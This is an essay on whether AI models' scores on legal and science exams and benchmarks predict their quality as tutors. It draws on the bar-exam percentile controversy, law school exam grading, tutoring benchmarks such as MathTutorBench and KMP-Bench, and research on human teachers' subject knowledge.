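The Professional Reasoning Benchmark (*PRBench*) is the least like an exam. Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) asked lawyers for questions that they or their clients would want answered, and discouraged theoretical ones. The legal part has 500 tasks, nearly half of them written from the point of view of someone without legal training. Each task has a rubric of 10 to 30 criteria with weights from −10 to +10, so a reply can lose points for, say, bringing in an irrelevant section of the tax code. The best model judges agreed with experts about as well as two experts agreed with each other.

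In November 2025, the best of 20 models earned about half of the available points on the legal tasks and 37% on the 250 hardest. The researchers chose those 250 because models scored worst on them, which partly explains the lower figure. Models still have much room to improve on the full set. Its grading rewards some things that a tutor also needs, such as admitting uncertainty, but it doesn't reward leaving part of the work to the person who asked.

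### GPT-4 and the 90th percentile

The bar exam shaped public opinion of AI and law more than any of these benchmarks did. In March 2023, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* reported that GPT-4 had scored 298 out of 400 on the Uniform Bar Exam, a licensing exam for US lawyers, and put this at about the 90th percentile. Its predecessor, GPT-3.5, had scored 213, or about the 10th percentile.

In *Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance*, Eric Martínez (2024) tried to find the source of the 90th-percentile figure. The organisation that writes the exam publishes no percentiles, and OpenAI cited no source. The figure matches an unofficial conversion chart based on the February sitting in Illinois. But most people who sit the exam in February have already failed it in July, and they score much lower than the usual candidates. Only 41% of Illinois candidates passed in February 2026, according to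 ABA Journal's *Repeat test takers drag down bar pass rates for February exam* (2026). Martínez then calculated the same score's percentile within other groups of candidates.

| People GPT-4 is compared with | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays and writing tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | ~90th | ~95th | ~69th |
| July candidates | ~68th | ~86th | ~48th |
| First-time candidates | ~62nd | ~79th | ~42nd |
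| Candidates who passed | 45th–48th | ~69th | ~15th |

The last row follows from the one above it. Martínez's figures imply that about 30% of first-time candidates fall short of 270, the most common pass mark. If GPT-4 beats 62% of first-timers, and 30 of those 62 failed, it beats (62 − 30) / (100 − 30), or about 46%, of the people who passed. (The paper gives the 48th percentile in its abstract and the 45th in its results.)

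GPT-4's total also depended on the multiple-choice half, where it scored 158 against an average of 144 for first-time takers. On the written half it scored 140, slightly below the estimated average. Martínez reproduced the multiple-choice score but doubted the written one because the graders had not followed the bar examiners' official procedure. GPT-4 still passed, but the common claim that it did "better than 90% of lawyers" was wrong by a wide margin, and GPT-4 was weakest on the part of the exam closest to explaining the law to someone.

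### Newer models on bar and law school exams

Descrybe's *AI Built for Law Outperforms ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini* (2026) reports that ChatGPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro each missed between 13 and 23 of 200 multiple-choice questions for the US bar exam, scoring between 88% and 94%. Descrybe has a product to sell, but if its figures are right, the multiple-choice half of the exam is close to saturated. The exam is also being replaced by the NextGen bar exam, which ten US jurisdictions had switched to by July 2026, according to NCBE (2026), the body that writes both.

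Law professors at Maryland have run a better test by grading models' answers to their own final exams on the same curve as their students' answers. GPT-4 Turbo would have received grades from B+ down to D. In spring 2025, o3 got three A+s, an A, an A−, two B+s and a B. A year later, GPT-5.5 got two A+s, five other grades in the A range and a B+, according to TaxProf Blog's *Is AI's Law School Exam Performance Plateauing?* (2026). The professors concluded that GPT-5.5 was not clearly better than o3, and perhaps slightly worse after allowing for an exam on which they had forgotten to give o3 part of the instructions.

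The grades suggest that progress on legal tasks may be levelling off. But there were only eight exams, and a model that already gets several A+ grades, the highest available, has little room to show improvement. A single professor's marks are also unreliable, as the 1968 study found. The grades do show that a model from 2025 or 2026 can usually write an exam answer as good as a strong student's.

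Results from other countries depend heavily on whether the exam requires writing. In India, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the top human scores on all four objective exams in *Are LLMs Court-Ready?* (2025), but on a written exam in practice and procedure, all five graders gave the human's answers higher marks. *TW-LegalBench* (2026), which uses Taiwanese exams, found GPT-4o and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B within 3% of each other on multiple choice, but Qwen got more than twice as many open-ended questions right. Five models met the threshold for Taiwan's bar exam, but none met the threshold for the judges' and prosecutors' exam.

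*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) tested eight models on a Thai bar exam with three essay questions, where the usual pass mark is 15 out of 30. Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro each scored 20, close to the best of 42 students, and Grok 4.1 Fast scored 8. The same models then marked essays, and their exam scores did not predict how closely their marks agreed with those of other graders. Marking is part of a teacher's job, and here it seems to have had little to do with answering well, though eight models are too few to be conclusive.

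### A driveway dispute

In one question from a first-year property exam at Stetson University, students must discuss the legal issues in a dispute over a driveway. Beth owns a plot called Whiteacre, and Abe owns one called Blackacre. Beth sells Whiteacre to Carl with a deed "reserving in Abe" an easement, which is a right to use someone else's land for a limited purpose, in this case as a driveway. Abe and Carl later quarrel, and Carl blocks the driveway and claims that Abe has no valid easement.

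> The issue is whether Beth could create an easement for Abe by reserving it in her deed to Carl. Under the traditional rule, which most states follow, a seller can hold back a right for herself but not for a third person. Abe was neither the seller nor the buyer, so the reservation fails and Carl may block the driveway. Some courts now enforce such a reservation if the intention is clear, as it is here, so Abe would win in those states.

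A student would earn marks for spotting the rule, explaining how states differ on it, applying both versions to the deed, and reaching a conclusion that depends on the state. A student who argued more strongly for Abe could score just as well.

Barros, Moore and Barros-King, in *Rethinking Generative AI's Performance on the Bar Exam*, gave this question to GPT-4 in three versions. When they asked it to discuss the issues, it listed general topics such as the wording of the deed and the intent of the parties but never mentioned the rule, which they judged a failing answer. When they asked whether the easement was valid, it missed the rule again. GPT-4 stated the rule only when they named it, and then it added a nonexistent exception and reached the wrong result. In August 2025 they tried GPT-5, which identified the rule and the modern alternative from the facts alone.

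They think this explains GPT-4's success on the bar exam, where the questions tend to contain words that point to the issue. It also suggests how a teacher might help a student who wrote GPT-4's first answer. Naming the rule would fix that answer, but the student would be just as likely to miss the next issue, because the skill they lacked was noticing issues. A teacher might instead ask who the parties to the deed were, what it means to "reserve" something, and whether Beth can hold back a right for a man who never had it.

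Once the student sees the problem, the teacher could have them argue Abe's side, and then change a fact. Suppose Beth had granted Abe the driveway in a separate deed a week before she sold to Carl. Abe would then have a good claim even under the traditional rule, and a student who can explain why has understood the rule. GPT-5's answer shows that it knows enough law to lead this conversation, but the exam can't show whether it would do so or just state the rule.

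### Law students working with AI

Most experiments with law students measure how well they perform with AI assistance. *AI Assistance in Legal Analysis* (Choi and Schwarcz, 2023) compared students' scores on law exams with and without GPT-4. Access to the model raised scores on simple multiple-choice questions but not on complex essays, and it helped the weakest students while lowering the scores of the best. *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) randomly assigned students to do realistic legal tasks with or without GPT-4. Students with GPT-4 worked much faster, but the quality of their work improved only slightly and unevenly.

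*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later trial with 127 students, which used o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, and Vincent AI, a legal research tool. O1-preview deepened the analysis in the students' work. So a better model did improve the work, but this trial again measured what students produced with AI help.

A randomised trial at the University of Minnesota comes closer to measuring learning. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?* describes the design. About 100 second- and third-year students had 75 minutes to read five sources on an unfamiliar area of law and write a memo setting out the rule. Half used Gemini 2.5 Pro. Everyone then took a six-question closed-book quiz and then spent an hour applying the rule to a client's problem, both without AI.

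The students who had used Gemini wrote memos that were 50% to 70% better, according to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*, and they also did better on the client's problem. The professors had expected that using AI first would weaken comprehension, but they found no such harm on the quiz. Students could consult their earlier memos while they worked on the client's problem, however, so the Gemini group had better notes to work from. The quiz is a better test of what students had learned, but its six questions could easily miss a modest difference in either direction. Gemini also helped students write a memo in this trial, which is a different task from tutoring.

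Evidence on AI as a law tutor is thinner still. TutorBench covers only science, mathematics and computing. In *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, by Stone, Salinas and colleagues, sixteen professors of contract law wrote 40 questions of the kind students ask after class, answered them, and compared human and AI answers without knowing who or what had written them. The professors preferred the AI answer in 75% of the comparisons. They flagged 3.5% of AI answers as harmful, against 12% of their colleagues' answers. The researchers had matched the AI answers to the human ones in length and structure, so the preference wasn't simply for longer replies. No students took part, and each answer was a single reply, so the study didn't test the kind of questioning that the driveway case calls for.

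Models could also help law students by marking their practice exams. Students usually get little feedback before the exam that counts, and Nagl cites evidence that individual feedback improves their grades. In *Grading Machines*, Cope, Frankenreiter and colleagues (2026) found that when a model had a detailed rubric, its marks correlated with a professor's at up to 0.93. They suggest using models to comment on practice exams, where a wrong mark would harm a student much less than in a final.

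## Why exam skill might or might not carry over to teaching

The driveway dispute didn't show whether a model that knows the rule would also be good at leading a student to it. There are two good arguments that it would and two that it might not, and they lead to different expectations about the data.

### Two arguments for carry-over

A tutor has to know whether the student's work is right. Suppose a student calculates 35 × 25 by adding 30 × 20 and 5 × 5, which gives 625 instead of 875. A tutor that can't do the multiplication may miss the mistake, and its patience and encouragement would then reinforce the wrong method.

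Checking a student's work can also be harder than solving the problem. A tutor who can calculate that 35 × 25 = 875 can tell a student that 625 is wrong, but needs a better grasp of multiplication to see that the student left out 30 × 5 and 5 × 20. Another student might multiply 35 by 100 and divide by 4. That gives 875, but the tutor still has to work out whether the method is sound or the student was lucky. The method is sound, but only for multiplying by 25.

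If this argument is right, tutoring should improve steeply with exam scores among models that still get the students' own problems wrong, then level off once models can solve and check nearly everything at the students' level. For tutoring in fractions, the levelling off would happen long before a model did well on GPQA. It might be gradual, though, because a confused student's reasoning can be harder to follow than the problem itself.

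Exam scores could also predict tutoring ability even if the exam doesn't resemble tutoring, because models' scores on very different tasks tend to rise together. Statisticians call what these scores have in common a general factor, and psychologists have long found one in people's scores on mental tests. If models get better at mathematics, law, programming and following instructions all at once, it would be odd if their tutoring didn't improve too.

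Researchers could test whether general ability or subject knowledge matters more for tutoring by comparing scores across subjects. If general ability matters more, a model's law exam score should predict how well it tutors physics almost as well as its physics exam score does. If the physics score is a much better predictor, subject knowledge is probably more important.

### Two arguments against

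Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, a program checks the final answers, and the training makes whatever led to a correct answer more likely. A reply that gives a good hint and then stops contains no final answer, so it receives no reward. The model therefore gets much practice at finishing solutions and none at stopping where a student could take over. This would explain the tendency Adak and colleagues described, of giving students the full answer.

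On this argument, if two models know the same amount, the one trained more heavily on problems with checkable answers should give away more answers when tutoring. The difference might shrink a lot when the prompt tells the model to act as a tutor, since a model may be able to withhold answers but not do so by default. Studies that use different prompts could therefore reach different conclusions about the same models.

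The last argument is that experts misjudge what beginners find hard. Suppose a student is told that an $80 repair bill includes a $20 call-out fee plus $15 an hour, and is asked how many hours the job took. A beginner can subtract the 20 and divide the remaining 60 by 15 to get 4, without any algebra. Solving the equivalent equation, 15*x* + 20 = 80, requires knowing the notation. But to someone who has used equations for years, the equation looks simpler than the word problem. A tutor with this blind spot would start with the equation and not understand why the student was lost. If models share this blind spot, those with the highest exam scores should be the worst at predicting which problems students will miss. Researchers can test this directly.

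All four arguments could be true at once. Solving skill might help with checking but also come with a habit of giving answers away. Such opposing effects could cancel out, so an overall correlation near zero between exam scores and tutoring wouldn't show that solving skill is irrelevant.

### Construct and predictive validity

Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability it is said to measure. An exam can have construct validity without predictive validity, or the reverse. GPQA might measure scientific knowledge very well but not predict teaching ability at all. It might also predict teaching ability fairly well without measuring it, because the same models happen to be good at both science and teaching.

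Benchmark creators often give little evidence that their benchmarks are valid. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 articles from leading conferences up to 2024 that introduced or substantially revised benchmarks for language models. Twenty-nine experts recorded what each benchmark was supposed to measure, what tasks it used, how it scored replies and what its creators claimed.

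Of the articles, 53.4% presented evidence of construct validity. Most defined the ability they meant to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. In 31.2% of the articles, the results were compared with a more realistic setting, which was the closest most of them came to checking predictive validity. Only 16.0% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so many published rankings may include differences due only to chance. The percentages are approximate because reviewers who coded the same article agreed only moderately (an average kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

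The review also explains how a good exam for people can be a poor sample of what a model will face. The AIME, an American mathematics competition, forbids calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A model's AIME score is therefore a bad guide to how it handles larger numbers. Exams have a similar limitation as a measure of tutoring, because their questions are carefully worded and self-contained, while a student's question can contain a mistake the student hasn't noticed. The battery question in TutorBench, for example, came from a student who had unknowingly reversed the roles of the two metals.

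In an Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) tried to measure construct validity with a statistical model, using scores from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public collection of benchmark results. Psychologists often use factor analysis for this, which infers hidden abilities from which scores rise and fall together. Applied to language models, it produced one dominant factor, but that factor seemed mostly to reflect the model's size, meaning the number of adjustable values in its network.

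Computer scientists use a different method that predicts scores from patterns related to an AI model's size but doesn't allow for error in the benchmarks. Kearns combined the two approaches in a "structured capabilities model", in which size affects a set of abilities and the abilities affect the scores, with some random error. The combined model fitted the data better for its complexity than factor analysis did, and the dominant factor disappeared. It also predicted scores on tasks left out of the fitting more accurately than the computer scientists' method did.

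This result weakens the argument from general ability but doesn't refute it. If larger models also tutor better, exam scores will predict tutoring across models of very different sizes, and a school that has only exam scores can use them to choose between such models. But for two models of about the same size, the shared factor gives little reason to expect the one with the higher exam score to tutor better. Extra training that raises a model's exam score also wouldn't necessarily improve its tutoring. However, the thesis didn't include any tutoring tasks, and companies mostly keep the sizes of their leading models secret, so it's hard to check whether the same holds for the models schools are likely to buy.

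### Range restriction

Range restriction can make even a close relationship between exam scores and teaching look weak among the leading models. How weak it looks depends on *r*, the correlation across all models, and *u*, the standard deviation of exam scores among the leading models divided by the standard deviation among all models.

If the relationship is a straight line, a model's teaching quality has a part that depends on its exam score and a part that doesn't. In units of the full spread, the part that doesn't has a variance of 1 − *r*², and this stays the same among the leading models. The part that does depend on the exam score shrinks with the range of scores, and has a standard deviation of *ru*. The correlation among the leading models is this standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of their teaching quality as a whole:

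$$r' = \frac{ru}{\sqrt{1-r^2+r^2u^2}}$$

Suppose the correlation across all models is 0.7, and the leading models' exam scores spread over a quarter of the full range, perhaps with a standard deviation of 4 points instead of 16. Then

$$r' = \frac{0.7\times0.25}{\sqrt{1-0.49+0.49\times0.0625}} = \frac{0.175}{0.735} \approx 0.24$$

If exam scores and teaching quality both follow bell curves, a buyer who picks the higher-scoring of two randomly chosen models has a ½ + arcsin(*r*)/π chance of getting the better teacher, where *r* is the correlation between the two measures. That chance is 75% when *r* is 0.7 and 58% when it is 0.24, compared with 50% for a coin toss. A study would need about 135 leading models to have an 80% chance of detecting the weaker correlation, and far fewer exist.

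The correlation among high-scoring models may be even lower than the formula suggests. If the benefit of solving skill levels off, as the argument about checking implies, the line is flatter at the top, which lowers the correlation there. Luck also accounts for a larger share of the differences between scores when the range is narrow. The six GPQA Diamond scores in OpenAI's table have a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, which is less than the standard error of each score.

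If a study finds no correlation between exam scores and tutoring quality among the newest models, that doesn't show that tutors can do without understanding the subject, because we would expect the same result if all the models understood it about equally well.

### What studies of human teachers found

Education researchers have studied for decades whether teachers who know more about a subject teach it better. *Those Who Understand* (Shulman, 1986) divides teachers' knowledge of their subject into three kinds. Content knowledge covers the facts and ideas of a subject and why they are true. Pedagogical content knowledge is knowledge of how to teach that subject, including useful ways to represent an idea and what makes a topic easy or hard to learn. Curriculum knowledge covers the order in which schools teach topics and the materials available. Exams like GPQA test only content knowledge.

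Hill, Rowan and Ball's *Effects of Teachers' Mathematical Knowledge for Teaching on Student Achievement* (2005) measured teachers' knowledge directly. Most earlier studies had used indirect measures, such as the courses teachers had taken. The study followed 1,190 first graders and 1,773 third graders in 115 American schools for a year. Their teachers answered up to 30 questions, 14 on mathematics that any educated adult might know and 16 on mathematics that mainly teachers need, such as judging whether three different ways of multiplying 35 by 25 work for any two whole numbers.

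For each standard deviation in the teacher's score, pupils made an extra half to two-thirds of a month's progress over the year. This effect was larger than that of the teacher's experience, certification or daily time spent on mathematics. Teachers' scores on a test of knowledge for teaching reading had no significant effect on mathematics gains. This is some evidence that teachers' knowledge of the subject mattered more than their general ability or teaching skill.

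In first grade, pupils of the lowest-scoring 20% of teachers gained nearly ten points less than pupils of the top tenth (the average gain was 58 points). Above that 20%, further knowledge made little consistent difference. In third grade, where the mathematics is harder, pupils of the bottom 30% of teachers gained less than pupils of the top 40%, and the benefit of further knowledge levelled off less sharply. This roughly fits the argument about checking, which predicts that harder material requires more knowledge. But the test mixed ordinary mathematics with mathematics specific to teaching, so we can't tell from the study how well a purely mathematical exam would have predicted the gains.

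The German COACTIV study tested teachers' knowledge of mathematics separately from their knowledge of how to teach it, known as pedagogical content knowledge. It followed 4,353 tenth-grade students in 194 classes and tested their 181 teachers (Baumert, Kunter and colleagues, 2010, *Teachers' Mathematical Knowledge, Cognitive Activation in the Classroom, and Student Progress*). One question on the mathematics test asked whether 0.999… equals 1, with detailed reasons. The pedagogical test asked teachers to explain to a student, in as many ways as possible, why (−1) × (−1) = 1. It also asked them to sketch a parallelogram to which students might fail to apply the area formula. A good answer is a parallelogram that leans so far that its height falls outside the base.

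Teachers' content knowledge and pedagogical content knowledge both predicted students' progress, but pedagogical content knowledge predicted it better, with a standardised coefficient of 0.42 against 0.30. Two similar classes whose teachers differed by two standard deviations in pedagogical content knowledge would end the year 0.33 to 0.46 standard deviations apart. This is a large difference, because an average class gained only 0.35 standard deviations over the year.

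The study also found that teachers with more pedagogical content knowledge set more demanding tasks and gave students more individual support. Content knowledge had practically no effect on either, and only brought the tasks closer to the tenth-grade curriculum. Baumert and colleagues still think teachers need it, because weak content knowledge limits how much pedagogical content knowledge they can develop. The two kinds of knowledge were also highly correlated, and the researchers estimated their effects separately. Some of the 0.30 may therefore arise because teachers who know more mathematics also tend to know more about teaching it, and that tendency alone can make an exam a useful predictor.

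Neither study assigned teachers to classes at random. Both adjusted for differences between students, but more knowledgeable teachers might also be more motivated. *The impact of teacher subject knowledge on student achievement* (Metzler and Woessmann, 2012) dealt with this problem by comparing the same teacher across two subjects. It used data from Peru, where many sixth graders had one teacher for both mathematics and reading, and where the government had tested pupils and teachers in both. The study tested whether pupils whose teacher knew mathematics better than reading also did better in mathematics than in reading. Motivation, patience and general teaching skill are the same in both subjects, so they can't explain such a difference. The main sample was 4,302 pupils in schools with only one sixth-grade class, so schools couldn't match pupils to teachers.

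Metzler and Woessmann's 2010 working paper on the same data shows how much errors in measurement can hide. Its uncorrected estimate was that a one standard deviation increase in a teacher's knowledge raised pupils' scores by 4.7% of a standard deviation. But the teacher tests were imprecise, with reliabilities of 0.74 in mathematics and 0.64 in reading, and the difference between two imprecise scores is even less precise. With a correlation of 0.424 between the tests, the reliability of the difference is

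$$\frac{0.74+0.64-2(0.424)}{2-2(0.424)} \approx 0.46$$

Dividing 4.7% by 0.46 gives about 10%. In the published version, the corrected effect is about 9% in mathematics, and the effects in reading are smaller and mostly not significant.

Of these studies, the Peruvian one comes closest to measuring whether an exam score matters for teaching, because its tests covered the subject and its design held general teaching skill constant. It gives good evidence that knowing more mathematics helps a teacher teach it, though the effect is modest. The schools were mostly small and rural, and the results may not apply to teachers who already know far more than they have to teach. The design also removes the effect of any general ability that helps equally in both subjects, so it can't show whether such an ability matters.

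Teachers don't always use what they know when they teach. *Mathematical knowledge for teaching and the mathematical quality of instruction* (Hill, Blunk and colleagues, 2008) found a strong link between teachers' knowledge and the mathematical quality of their lessons. But in its five case studies, several factors helped or hindered teachers in using that knowledge.

### The expert blind spot

Some evidence suggests that advanced study can make teachers worse at judging what students find difficult. In *Expert blind spot among preservice teachers*, Nathan and Petrosino (2003) asked 48 people training to be secondary-school teachers how hard students would find various algebra problems. Those with more advanced mathematics education were more likely to think that students must master equations before they can solve story problems, but students' actual results didn't follow this order.

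Lo (2006), in *Exploring the relationship between mathematics content knowledge and pedagogical content knowledge*, repeated the study with 40 trainee teachers and got the same overall result. But one trainee Lo interviewed, who had done well on the algebra test, still put the verbal problems first, as students' results suggest a teacher should. Expertise therefore tends to produce the blind spot but does not always. Lo also reports that in the original study, the trainees who misjudged the problems had taken fewer courses on how to teach mathematics, which may partly explain their error.

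Both studies were small, and neither measured whether students learned less from teachers with the blind spot. The Peruvian results suggest that in mathematics, at least in primary school, any such harm is smaller than the benefit of knowing the subject.

### Does a test of tutoring predict tutoring?

If subject exams predict teaching only modestly, a test of tutoring skill might predict it much better. *AI-Driven Assessment of Human Tutors* (Thomas, Kamikazi and colleagues, 2026) studied 86 American undergraduates who tutored middle-school students in mathematics online. The tutors took six short lessons on skills such as giving praise, reacting to errors and prompting students to explain. Each lesson tested them on what they would do in a described situation. A model then graded transcripts of their real sessions for the same skills.

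Tutors who scored one standard deviation higher in training scored 0.25 standard deviations higher in real sessions. For individual skills, correlations ranged from −0.02 (reacting to errors) to 0.28 (giving praise), and only two of the six were statistically significant. Written answers predicted performance in real sessions better than multiple-choice answers did.

Range restriction probably explains part of the weak link between lesson scores and real tutoring, since tutors averaged over 90% on three of the lessons before they had learned anything. The grading was also weak, because the model agreed poorly with human graders on some skills, and the humans had checked only ten transcripts. The researchers didn't measure what the students learned. Thomas and colleagues suggest another explanation, that the lessons presented a situation and asked for a response, whereas in a real session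 the tutor first has to notice that a response is needed. Exams have the same limitation. If a test of tutoring skill predicts real tutoring only weakly, a chemistry exam is unlikely to predict it well.

### Why models may differ from teachers

These results come from people, whose knowledge of a subject and of how to teach it develop together. People who study mathematics for years also watch others teach it during that time. In Germany, the teachers who had gone through the more demanding university programme tended to know more about both the subject and how to teach it, which is one reason the two kinds of knowledge were so highly correlated.

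A model acquires most of its knowledge by learning to predict text, and later training shapes how it replies. Developers can change either its knowledge or its way of replying a good deal without changing the other. For example, a company can add a million competition problems to the training without changing how the model responds to students. It can also tell the same model, in a single paragraph of instructions, to ask questions and withhold answers, whereas a human teacher couldn't change habits that quickly. A correlation between knowledge and teaching among models therefore depends partly on what companies choose to train for, and it could change from one year's models to the next.

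The argument about checking carries over to models better than the other findings do, because any tutor, human or not, needs to know whether the student's method works. The blind spot is less certain to carry over, because people seem to develop it when practice makes hard steps feel automatic, and models learn differently. Models were trained on a great deal of writing by teachers about the mistakes students make, so they may have some pedagogical content knowledge from the start. But they were also trained on many textbooks that introduce the equation before the story problem, and may have picked up the blind spot from those.

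The leading models are also far above the level of knowledge at which a primary-school teacher starts to struggle. Hill and colleagues found that the most important distinction in first grade was whether a teacher was in the bottom fifth for knowledge. The human evidence therefore suggests that a few extra points on GPQA matter very little when a school is choosing a mathematics tutor for young children. This evidence is less relevant to tutoring for a graduate physics course, where even a strong model may still get the students' problems wrong.

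## Tutoring benchmarks set beside exam scores

Several benchmarks test AI models directly on tutoring. Some score the same models on both tutoring and problem solving, and others cover models whose exam scores are known from elsewhere. When the models differed a lot in general ability, the better solvers usually got better marks for tutoring. But models specialised for mathematics did badly, and most of the leading general models have improved little at tutoring since 2025, even though exam scores have kept rising. A model graded nearly all of these tests and no learner received the replies, so high marks don't necessarily mean that anyone would learn more.

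### MathTutorBench

MathTutorBench has seven tasks. The first is to solve 1,319 grade-school word problems from GSM8K. In the second, the model breaks a solution into guiding questions, and a program checks how closely their wording matches a reference set. The next three deal with a student's work. The model has to decide whether a solution is correct, find the first wrong step, and work out the right answer itself after a conversation in which the student gave a wrong one. In the last two, the model takes over from a human teacher and writes the next reply to the student, once with a short prompt and once with a longer prompt that lists good practices such as asking guiding questions.

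There is no answer key for a teacher's reply, so Macina and colleagues trained a reward model, a small language model that gives each reply a score for quality. They trained it on pairs of replies in which one was better than the other. In some pairs, the better reply was a teacher's question about the student's thinking and the worse one was part of the worked solution. In others, people had already checked the replies for eight qualities, such as locating the mistake and keeping the answer back, and the better reply had more of them. If *r* is the score, training tries to make this quantity small for each pair:

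$$-\log \sigma\left(r_{\text{better}} - r_{\text{worse}} - m\right)$$

Here σ turns any number into a probability, and *m* is an optional margin for pairs in which one reply is much better. The quantity is small only when the better reply gets a clearly higher score.

Macina and colleagues tested the reward model on 482 replies by novice teachers that expert teachers had rewritten. The model picked the expert's version 84% of the time. Ordinary language models prompted to act as judges did so less than 70% of the time. Reward models built for general chat did little better than chance, apparently because a good teaching reply is quite different from a good chat reply.

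A tutor model's scaffolding score is the share of its replies that the reward model scores higher than the human teacher's. The table lists the eight models, best solver first.

| Model | Problems solved | Scaffolding score, short prompt | Scaffolding score, prompt with teaching advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| LearnLM 1.5 Pro | 94% | 64% | 68% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91% | 63% | 70% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | 50% | 82% |
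| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 88% | 6% | 7% |
| SocraticLM | 73% | 39% | 39% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70% | 61% | 67% |
| ScienceTutor | 62% | 37% | 48% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60% | 64% | 63% |

LearnLM, SocraticLM and ScienceTutor are models trained for tutoring, and Qwen2.5-Math is specialised for mathematics. A number followed by B gives a model's size in billions of parameters, the adjustable values in its network.

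Pearson's correlation between problem solving and the short-prompt scaffolding score is

$$r = \frac{-0.0116}{\sqrt{0.1336\times0.2876}} \approx -0.06$$

which is practically zero. Qwen2.5-Math alone contributes −0.040 to the top of the fraction, while the other seven models together contribute +0.028. Without Qwen2.5-Math, the correlation is +0.33. With the longer prompt, it is +0.09 for all eight models and +0.58 for the other seven. None of these figures is statistically significant, because with so few models a correlation has to exceed about 0.7 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

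The table doesn't show that better solvers tend to scaffold worse, as they would if the trade-off that Macina and colleagues describe held for models in general. LearnLM, which solved the most problems, and Llama 3.2 3B, which solved the fewest, tied for the best scaffolding score on the short prompt.

SocraticLM is a version of Qwen2.5-Math that its developers trained further on tutoring conversations. In the table, it scores 39% for scaffolding, compared with 6% for the original, but solves 73% of the problems instead of 88%. Further training for tutoring seems to have reduced this small model's solving skill, but that doesn't mean a more capable model has to be a worse tutor.

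Qwen2.5-Math's score of 6% also depends on how the researchers defined good teaching. They trained the reward model to treat worked solutions as bad replies, and a model specialised for solving problems probably writes many such solutions. Advice in the prompt didn't help Qwen2.5-Math, but it raised GPT-4o's score from 50% to 82%. GPT-4o looks like a strong solver and a middling tutor with the short prompt, but it has the best scaffolding score in the table with the longer one.

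Llama 3.2 3B gets four in ten grade-school math problems wrong, yet the reward model scored its replies above the teacher's 64% of the time. This suggests that the scaffolding score depends little on getting the mathematics right. Llama would presumably mislead many students, even if its questions sounded good.

Longer conversations may require more understanding. When the preceding conversation was about six turns long instead of three, the three Llama models' scores fell from above 60% to below 50%, while LearnLM's stayed at 66%. With the longer conversations, the correlation between the seven models' scores and their problem solving was about 0.6, mostly because of LearnLM.

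### What specialising in mathematics costs

KMP-Bench, a test of mathematics tutoring up to eighth grade, separates the effect of specialised training from that of model size. In *From Solver to Tutor*, Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) generated 4,600 tutoring conversations and cut each one off just before the tutor spoke. The model under test is told to write the next reply using a given teaching principle, such as giving feedback or setting practice. Gemini 2.0 Flash then compares this reply with the original. On a sample of 300 replies, its judgements matched human graders' about 90% of the time.

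In a separate test, models solve a problem and then two harder follow-up problems. Four models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family took both tests.

| Model | Last follow-up problem solved | Tutoring win rate |
|---|---|---|
| General, 72B | 82.2% | 58.3% |
| Mathematics, 72B | 83.2% | 30.8% |
| General, 7B | 71.0% | 54.7% |
| Mathematics, 7B | 76.1% | 23.6% |

The larger general model beats the smaller one at both solving and tutoring, and the same is true of the two mathematics models. But at either size, the mathematics model solves slightly more problems than the general model and is much worse at tutoring. Whether solving and tutoring appear to improve together therefore depends on which models are compared. Across all ten models with scores on both tests, the correlation is about +0.39, so better solvers tended to tutor better, but with many exceptions.

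Training for tutoring doesn't always reduce solving skill. Shi and colleagues trained a 7B mathematics model on 150,000 tutoring conversations, mixed with ordinary chat. Its tutoring win rate was 37.0%, compared with 23.6% for Qwen's own 7B mathematics model, and it solved slightly more problems (77.5% against 76.1%). Some of this gain may come from familiarity, since the training conversations were produced by much the same process as the test. The new model still tutored worse than the general 7B model, which had no tutoring training.

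Shi and colleagues also examined 676 replies that had lost to the original, all by DeepSeek-V3, one of the two best tutors on the benchmark. About a third of them either gave away too much or offered too little help to be useful. In another quarter, the model did something easier than the task in the prompt, such as asking the student about earlier work instead of setting a practice problem. Better mathematics would have fixed few of these replies, because factual mistakes were not the main problem.

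### School science with pictures

*Is your multimodal large language model a good science tutor?* (Liu, Wang and Zhang, 2025) tested ten models that can read images, using about 2,000 school science questions from the ScienceQA dataset. Each model wrote a short tutorial on every question. GPT-4o then played a school student and rated the tutorials from 1 to 5 on qualities such as clarity and how well they encouraged the student to reason.

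Models that solved more of the questions often got higher tutoring ratings, but not always. CogVLM2 solved 97% of the questions and its tutorials averaged only 2.30, while GPT-4o solved 87% and averaged 4.88. Liu and colleagues concluded that a good tutor needs some problem-solving ability, but that this ability alone isn't enough.

They also suggest that some of the models had seen the questions during training. If CogVLM2 had memorised many of the answers, its 97% score overstates its understanding, and its poor tutorials don't show that a model with real understanding would teach badly. The tutoring ratings also have a weakness, because GPT-4o was both the judge and the top-rated tutor.

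In a further experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2-VL-2B, a small model with an average rating of 1.68, on pairs of tutorials in which GPT-4o had picked the better one. Its average rose to 3.35. The training tutorials contained some science, but a rating that doubles this easily probably depends more on how a model explains things than on how much science it knows.

### TutorBench

TutorBench's leaderboard includes much newer models than the other tests. The model has to clear up a student's confusion about an explanation, assess a student's solution, or give a hint without revealing the answer. Each situation has between 3 and 39 criteria, and Srinivasa and colleagues calculate the score as

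$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_i w_i r_i}{\sum_{w_i>0} w_i}$$

where *w* is a criterion's weight (5, 1 or −5) and *r* is 1 if the judge finds that the criterion describes the reply and 0 if it doesn't. A model's overall score is its average over all the situations.

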